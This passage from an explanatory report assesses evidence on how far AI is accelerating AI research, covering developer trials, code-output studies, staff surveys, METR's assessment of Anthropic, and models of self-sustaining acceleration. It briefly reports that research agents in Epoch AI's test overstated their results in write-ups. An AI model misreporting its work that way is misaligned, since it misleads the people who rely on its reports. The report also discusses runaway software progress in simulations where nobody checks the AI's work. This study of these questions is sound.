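Kwa's 2.5 is in the middle of the range for mixed code before adjusting for wordiness, so it is reasonable only if AI's help with other work roughly makes up for the wordiness. A figure near 2 better fits the evidence on code alone. In April 2026, before Anthropic published its code figures, Greenblatt guessed about 1.55. The choice matters less for AI progress, where the estimates in the table range only from 1.2 to 1.5.

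### Trials with developers

A randomized trial avoids the problem of counting lines of code, because researchers can fix the tasks first and then compare how long they take. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

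Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown result is out of date, since those models are several generations old and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial also studied people who knew their code extremely well, which leaves less for an AI tool to add. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports earlier company experiments that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an autocomplete tool. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. But a count of completed tasks can also rise because developers split their work into smaller pieces, which could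 not happen in METR's trial.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), it covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

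An 18% cut in time is a speed-up of 1.22, and a 4% cut is a speed-up of 1.04. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the true speed-up was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 hours with AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

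Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The large, open-ended jobs where AI might have helped most were also hard to describe as well-defined tasks.

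Working on several tasks at once also made the speed-up harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one job and works on another while it runs can't easily say how long either took, and a trial that times tasks separately may miss much of the benefit. METR calls its new results "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst reweighted the data towards the kinds of tasks and developers that gained most, and got a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% for the trial as a whole. Reweighting can't recover tasks that nobody submitted, so the real figure could be higher. The trial is good evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 had ended, but it can't rule out a researcher speed-up of 2 at a company whose staff use the best agents all day.

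### From code to finished software

Studies of developers' ordinary work cover far more people than the trials and can track more of what happens to the code. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tracked tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They estimate that engineers who took up either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review.) The increase lasted all four months, so novelty alone does not explain it. Microsoft's engineers already had AI tools in their code editors, so the 24% is only the gain from adding agents.

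*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. It measures output at each stage from typing a line of code to releasing a program. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

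| Output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain does not reach users. The number of new programs in large app stores also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as code review, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort.

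These results are a reason for caution about Kwa's method. Under the square-root rule, 17.3 times as many lines would mean a speed-up of about 4, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. And in Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would fit Anthropic's eightfold increase only if its researchers coded about 270 times as fast as before and spent 1.5% of their time coding. The two elasticities measure somewhat different things, since one links the stages of making software and the other links coding to the rest of research. Still, the simplest explanation for the figures is that many of the extra lines add little.

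Release counts are an imperfect measure because one release can contain many more improvements than another. Most code at an AI company is also never released publicly. A researcher who writes a script to test an idea is done with it once the result is in, and doesn't need to launch a product. The GitHub data exclude such internal software, so less could be lost between code and results in AI research than in the app stores.

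Managers struggle with the same question. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organization where AI-written code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The participant had no way to put a monetary value on the extra code.

### What self-reports are worth

Surveys are the easiest way to measure a speed-up. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Greenblatt considers a fourfold researcher speed-up very unlikely and criticizes the company for publishing so little about how it asked the question.

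Survey wording matters because people tend to report how much faster they work, when the useful measure is how much more value they produce. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, about both. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR expected this pattern if people use AI partly for less valuable work.

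Even the lower figures could be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group.

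That trial is still the only study METR knows of that compares measured and reported gains for the same people on the same tasks, and the reported gains were about 40 percentage points too high. The trial involved only 16 people and much weaker tools, so the same correction shouldn't be applied to every survey. But it shows that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

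Estimates based on records of people's work with AI involve less guesswork. In another exercise, METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 and had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work. By this estimate, AI reduced the time each person needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, because the model tended to overestimate human working time and because staff did some of the work only because AI made it easy. The figures also cover only the work done in these sessions, not the rest of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day, and at normal speed in meetings for the other half, gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

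Self-reports are more useful for tracking change than for measuring the size of the gain at any one time. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. If their bias stayed roughly constant, the rise is more informative than either number, and its direction matches METR's trials. To better estimate the size of the gain, METR suggests that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, instead of asking individuals how much faster they feel.

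## How much AI is speeding up AI development today

Estimates based on code depend on an assumption about how much of the code turns into research. An alternative is to measure how fast a company's models improve and then estimate how much of any acceleration AI caused. METR took this approach in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

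### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team worked on the assessment for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, staffing data, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was helping and its forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

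Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organizations very uncertain. The full report therefore might not settle the matter.

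The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. The table shows how much faster the index has risen since October 2025 than it did before.

| Analysis | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR tentatively judges that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

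The AI progress speed-up is therefore somewhat smaller than 1.9. That figure is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make models improve about 1.7 times as fast. If the right starting figure is 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. The estimates from Anthropic's code ranged from 1.2 to 1.5, so the two approaches agree only if the lower figures from METR's analysis are right.

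### How the index works

Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model ability. Both use item response theory, the method from educational testing that Zhu used to adjust prices for quality. In its standard form, the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

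Here, *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. Beyond that, gains in ability hardly change the score, so the index needs a supply of harder tests to keep measuring progress.

A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough results overlap. A guide titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

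Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting AI ability against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. It measures acceleration as the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, that the recent line in METR's graph rises by 29 points a year. If the ratio were 1.9, the earlier line would rise by about 15 points a year.

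With so few models, the answer depends on which ones the analyst includes and which trend shapes the analyst allows. To test whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compares seven shapes, from a single straight line to an exponential curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change in pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.) Unreleased models rule out a jump alone, because they continue to rise faster than the old trend. There could also have been both a jump and a faster pace, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

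### Progress on tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where success can be checked by a computer or against an answer key. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, because it needs a signal of success after each attempt. A developer that spends more on this training could double its rate of progress on the index while its models improve much more slowly at choosing a research question or judging an ambiguous result. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the skills that are easiest to train are also the easiest to build tests for.

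Records of real work suggest that AI models complete much shorter tasks than their capability scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that their models complete for staff 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. It compares these with estimates of the same quantity based on the models' scores on a capability index. The index-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the index implied tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

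Some of this gap comes from what researchers ask agents to do. A benchmark task has clear instructions and a known solution, but a researcher may ask for something vague or impossible, and the agent's failure still counts against it. Researchers also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down. These objections apply more to the size of the gap than to Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. But even that finding may not reflect progress at Anthropic, which has not published similar data and could be ahead.

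Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models work that its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, so a high score does not guarantee work of that standard.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

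The timing is consistent with AI being a cause. Claude's share of the code added at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. But many other things changed at the company over those months, and the strongest alternative explanation is a change in training methods.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models went through a similar acceleration in mid-to-late 2024. Their rate of progress on Epoch AI's public index roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI help had added a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models, the leading models should now be improving about four times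 as fast as the original trend. Each company seems to have sped up only once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This explanation also accounts for the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers. OpenAI's earlier acceleration raises the industry's starting rate, which makes Anthropic's later acceleration look smaller by comparison. The explanation is also partly consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered more than AI help in late 2025.

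They disagree about why progress is still fast. METR attributes most of the current pace to AI, but according to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. The public trend doesn't show which account is right, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024. METR's view deserves some extra weight because its team saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and training compute, though the 80% figure is the hardest of its main results to check.

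### Cotra's inference that researchers are ten times as fast

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, counting all of their work, including thinking and reading. Cotra made this argument a day after the assessment was published, without having worked on it or seen its redacted parts.

The argument starts from the two sources of AI progress, which are larger training runs and better software. Their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose software used to provide two-thirds of progress. To double the total, software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast:

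⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ × 1 = 2

If software used to provide half of progress, software progress has to become three times as fast. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step is from software to the people who develop it. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula like Greenblatt's, but gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

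pace of software progress = (research labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

With no extra experiment compute, doubling the pace of AI development takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour that first doubled the pace is not enough to sustain that doubled pace several months later. This raises the estimate to about 10, which Cotra calls very uncertain. That figure is close to the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models.

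#### Testing the assumptions

The inference magnifies any error in its starting point. METR's 80% judgement implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, instead of twice as fast, and the all-developer figure implies 1.3. The result depends as much on the exponent on labour. The table repeats the first two steps across the range that Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had considered somewhat plausible, and assumes that software used to provide two-thirds of progress.

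| AI progress speed-up | Researcher speed-up needed, labour exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |

The assumption about experiment compute also raises the estimate. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, the 6.3 in the table would fall to 3.1. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company can also move chips between training and experiments.

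The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce chips. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5 instead of 1, with equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of software progress with the same experiment compute. Doubling overall progress requires software progress to be at least 2.5 times as fast, so faster researchers alone could not achieve it.

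The adjustment for harder ideas is reasonable in direction, but its size is a judgement. Cotra moves from a range of 4 to 9 to a figure of 10 without a measurement of how quickly Anthropic's ideas are getting harder to find. (How this effect limits further acceleration is a separate question.)

The staff reports give little independent support. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and the median answer in Anthropic's March survey was only about 4. Kwa's estimate from code, for the second quarter of 2026, was about 2.5. Better models since then could have raised the true figure, but reaching 10 by October would require it to quadruple in a few months. With an exponent of 0.5, the public evidence suggests a researcher speed-up of about 2 to 6, and a little more if ideas have become much harder to find. A speed-up of 10 is possible, but only if several uncertain assumptions are wrong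 in the same direction.

Cotra's central point holds despite these objections. Under every set of assumptions in the table, speeding up AI progress by a given amount requires speeding up research labour by more. Anyone who accepts METR's doubling and attributes it to AI should therefore expect researchers' work to have changed a great deal.

### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public statements became stronger during 2026, though they used different measures. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, included the survey in which staff reported producing four times as much. Redwood Research asked the company to also publish an estimate that its leaders would endorse.

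In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

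The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. The policy, as Cotra summarizes it, sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress":

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

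In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that such risks were very low.

Later system cards gave figures from the index, which Mowshowitz reports as 1.5 or more in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. Adding the latest internal models brought the estimate to METR's 1.9. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy, though Cotra thinks it already has.

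That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. METR's main estimate is just under two, and its interval includes values well below that. The policy also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, while METR uses a trend line from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes any slower stretches. The second condition is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

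### Comparable evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, but no single estimate of how much faster its research is going. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they ran for less total time than people worked.

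Agent hours measure effort, and an agent can spend many hours on work that turns out to be useless. A better sign is that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time.

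OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring training runs much more, and one support team had stopped holding office hours because so few researchers came. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. Agents also needed supervision on longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

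OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. In November, a follow-up also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) added the company's own capability index and described agents' performance as uneven. Naam's finding that agents reliably complete only short tasks in everyday research is based on this data. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because an agent that can sometimes finish a three-day task with guidance may still fail one in five short tasks when working alone.

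Google's accounts appear to conflict. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with only some parts of research becoming automated. On November 29, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18 (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

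The two statements may both be true. Faisal describes AI helping with parts of the process (design, settings, training data and debugging), and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. AI could also help Google turn one advance into several products without speeding up the next advance. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so their release dates are weak evidence of how fast the best model is improving. Google's technical report is more careful evidence but older, and neither statement comes with a public measurement like METR's.

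### Tests of AI doing research alone

Researchers can test directly whether AI can carry out a research project without a person supplying the idea. In one such test, Epoch AI had agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models in the main test had never seen the paper that introduced it. They could run experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

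Epoch AI scored each agent by how much of the human method's improvement it achieved. If the human method raised performance by 20 points, for example, an agent's method that raised it by 3 points would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%. The agents also claimed more in their write-ups than their results supported. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

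The result is strong evidence that these models could not reliably match a good human discovery, but it covers only one discovery, a success that its inventors chose to publish. Most human attempts to improve a training method fail too, so an average researcher given the same task might also have scored far below 100%.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can build and run everything a study needs and still fail to produce acceptable research.

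METR tested judgement more directly in its November 20 update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's earlier measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. It had been doubling every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with checkable answers stayed on its exponential trend.

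AI has made discoveries on problems where a computer can score each attempt. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms, has done this, and other AI systems have helped shorten the time it takes to train a small language model in a public speed contest. In a July note, METR (2026) explained that such cases are hard to convert into a rate of acceleration because we can't easily tell how much human effort they replaced, and because people report successes far more often than failures.

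### How research can speed up without AI inventors

AI agents can speed up research even if they would score zero on a test of invention. Suppose a researcher needs one day to develop an idea, eight days to build and debug the experiment, and one day to interpret the result. If one idea in twenty works, the researcher finds an improvement every 200 working days on average. If agents cut the building and debugging to one day while the researcher still supplies every idea, each idea takes three days instead of ten. An improvement then arrives every 60 days, more than three times as often.

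In practice, agents could help more than this. When experiments take less effort, researchers can try ideas they would once have rejected as too much trouble, and some of those will work. OpenAI's troubleshooting data suggests that agents can also fix failed training runs overnight, which would reduce the time expensive chips spend idle.

In this example, though, the researcher could become at most five times as fast, because each idea would still need two days of human work even if building took no time. To run five times as many experiments, the company would need five times the chips for testing, unless the agents reduced the computing each experiment needs. To make the researcher ten times as fast, AI would also have to save time on thinking and interpretation, or run so many more experiments that researchers could do with less of both.

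Agents' failures at open-ended research are therefore weak evidence against METR's finding that progress has sped up, since help with engineering could produce much of that speedup. They are stronger evidence against Cotra's tenfold estimate, which requires large gains in the parts of research where AI has so far done worst. However, Epoch AI tested public models, and Anthropic's staff may have used better ones. Repeating the test with the internal models included in METR's index would reduce that uncertainty.

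## Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

METR's assessment suggests that AI may have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but that doesn't mean the pace will keep rising. The acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to bring the next improvement sooner, with the same chips and staff. That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much AI researchers can do without more hardware.

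### How cheaper inference becomes research labour

If an AI company's engineers halve the computation each research agent needs, the company can run 20,000 agents on the same chips that previously ran 10,000.

Companies can also add AI labour by giving agents more chips. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use these agents, valued at customer prices. Efficiency gains of about threefold a year can explain only a small part of growth that fast. Most of it must come from the company moving computing power to agents, which can't continue once agents use most of the chips.

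*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's chips could run. It starts from projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. It then calculates how many chips that memory could supply and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Stewart gives the result as about 30 to 170 million agents using the best models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would supply as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

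These figures describe three years of chip production, not the chips running today, and slow data-centre construction could delay the use of those chips. The figures also measure hours but not quality. No model in Epoch AI's November test of real work met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Most of the chips will serve customers, which leaves far fewer agents for AI research. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projects that one leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million AI researchers by the end of 2027. A company with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run between 180,000 and 1 million research agents on 6% of its chips. The numbers are similar, but AI 2027 assumes superintelligent researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, while Li and Bye assume today's models.

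Twice as many agents also won't do twice as much research, because some will try the same ideas and all will need chips for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers would at first make software progress only about 1.23 times as fast.

### The threshold at one

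The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency, while if r is 0.5, it raises efficiency by only 41%.

The simplest case assumes that AI does all the research, that no effort is duplicated, and that experiments never run short of chips. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling also gave the company twice as many AI researchers, who do the work twice as fast. Therefore

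time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is one, the work and the workforce both double, so every doubling of efficiency takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above one, and more if it is below. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.07 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling's length, relative to the last | 1.19 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
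| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 11.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 8 months | 0.5 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 24.6 years | 8.2 years | 3.3 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the formula fits infinitely many of them into 41 months, compared with almost 23 years when r is 1.07. An r slightly above one meets the definition of a self-sustaining acceleration, but people might struggle to distinguish it from steady progress for the first few years.

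The starting pace matters as much as r, because all the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, ten doublings at r = 1.07 would take about eight months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that fully automating research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

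A jump of that size could produce a burst of progress even if r were below one. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as well as in cost, and that it supplied half of all AI progress. Software alone would then have to double 24 times to match three years of AI progress at the recent rate. If it started at eight times the old pace, with r fixed at 0.8 and their central allowance for duplicated effort and scarce experiments, this would take about 17 months. Progress would slow throughout that period but remain much faster than before.

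r can't stay above one forever either, because every task requires some computation. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily as software approaches a ceiling, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can automate research. In their central case, r starts at 1.2 and falls below one about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so the acceleration sustains itself until then and fades afterwards.

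One set of simulations gives roughly a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Both figures assume that AI can already do all of the research and that nobody pauses to check its work. The assumed limit on how far AI can improve is mostly guesswork, based on how much more efficiently people learn than AI does and how much better a machine might learn than people do.

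### Tadepalli's two conditions

A single r treats research as one kind of work. Tadepalli's model instead divides it into tasks and tracks both capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on research:

maximum research output = human staff × (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

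With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most 5.9-fold if AI could do half the tasks, and at most 366-fold if it could do 90%. Research output will therefore reach a ceiling unless AI keeps becoming able to do more of the tasks.

Efficiency also has to keep improving. Research output can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, and with a fixed stock of chips, only efficiency gains can add AI labour.

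A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires that

- each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency
- each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the ceiling set by human-only tasks.

Tadepalli calls the corresponding numbers of doublings "efficiency returns" and "capability returns." Both must exceed one for the acceleration to sustain itself, and the lower of the two eventually determines whether progress speeds up or slows.

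#### Putting numbers on the conditions

Past growth rates give an estimate of each return. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.86 log points) since late 2022. Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, METR's measure of the longest tasks that models complete half the time. Three figures convert it into a share of tasks:

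- The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year.
- About 46% of that growth came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out.
- A 1% longer horizon reduces the work that only people can do by about 1.31%. This comes from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. It means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, so 100 hours of such work would fall to 40 and then to 16.

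The capability returns are then

(1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. Each doubling of research effort would raise the ceiling about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
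| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

In 37% of the simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. It is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so different ranges would give a different share. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

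The capability estimate is weakly supported but has some room for error. The 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers it to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to just under 1.4. An elasticity of zero, meaning that tasks can't substitute for one another at all, would on its own also reduce returns to just under 1.4. The two changes together would reduce them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so AI's progress on open-ended research could be slower than its progress on these tasks.

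#### Why the 13-fold price fall doesn't belong in the calculation

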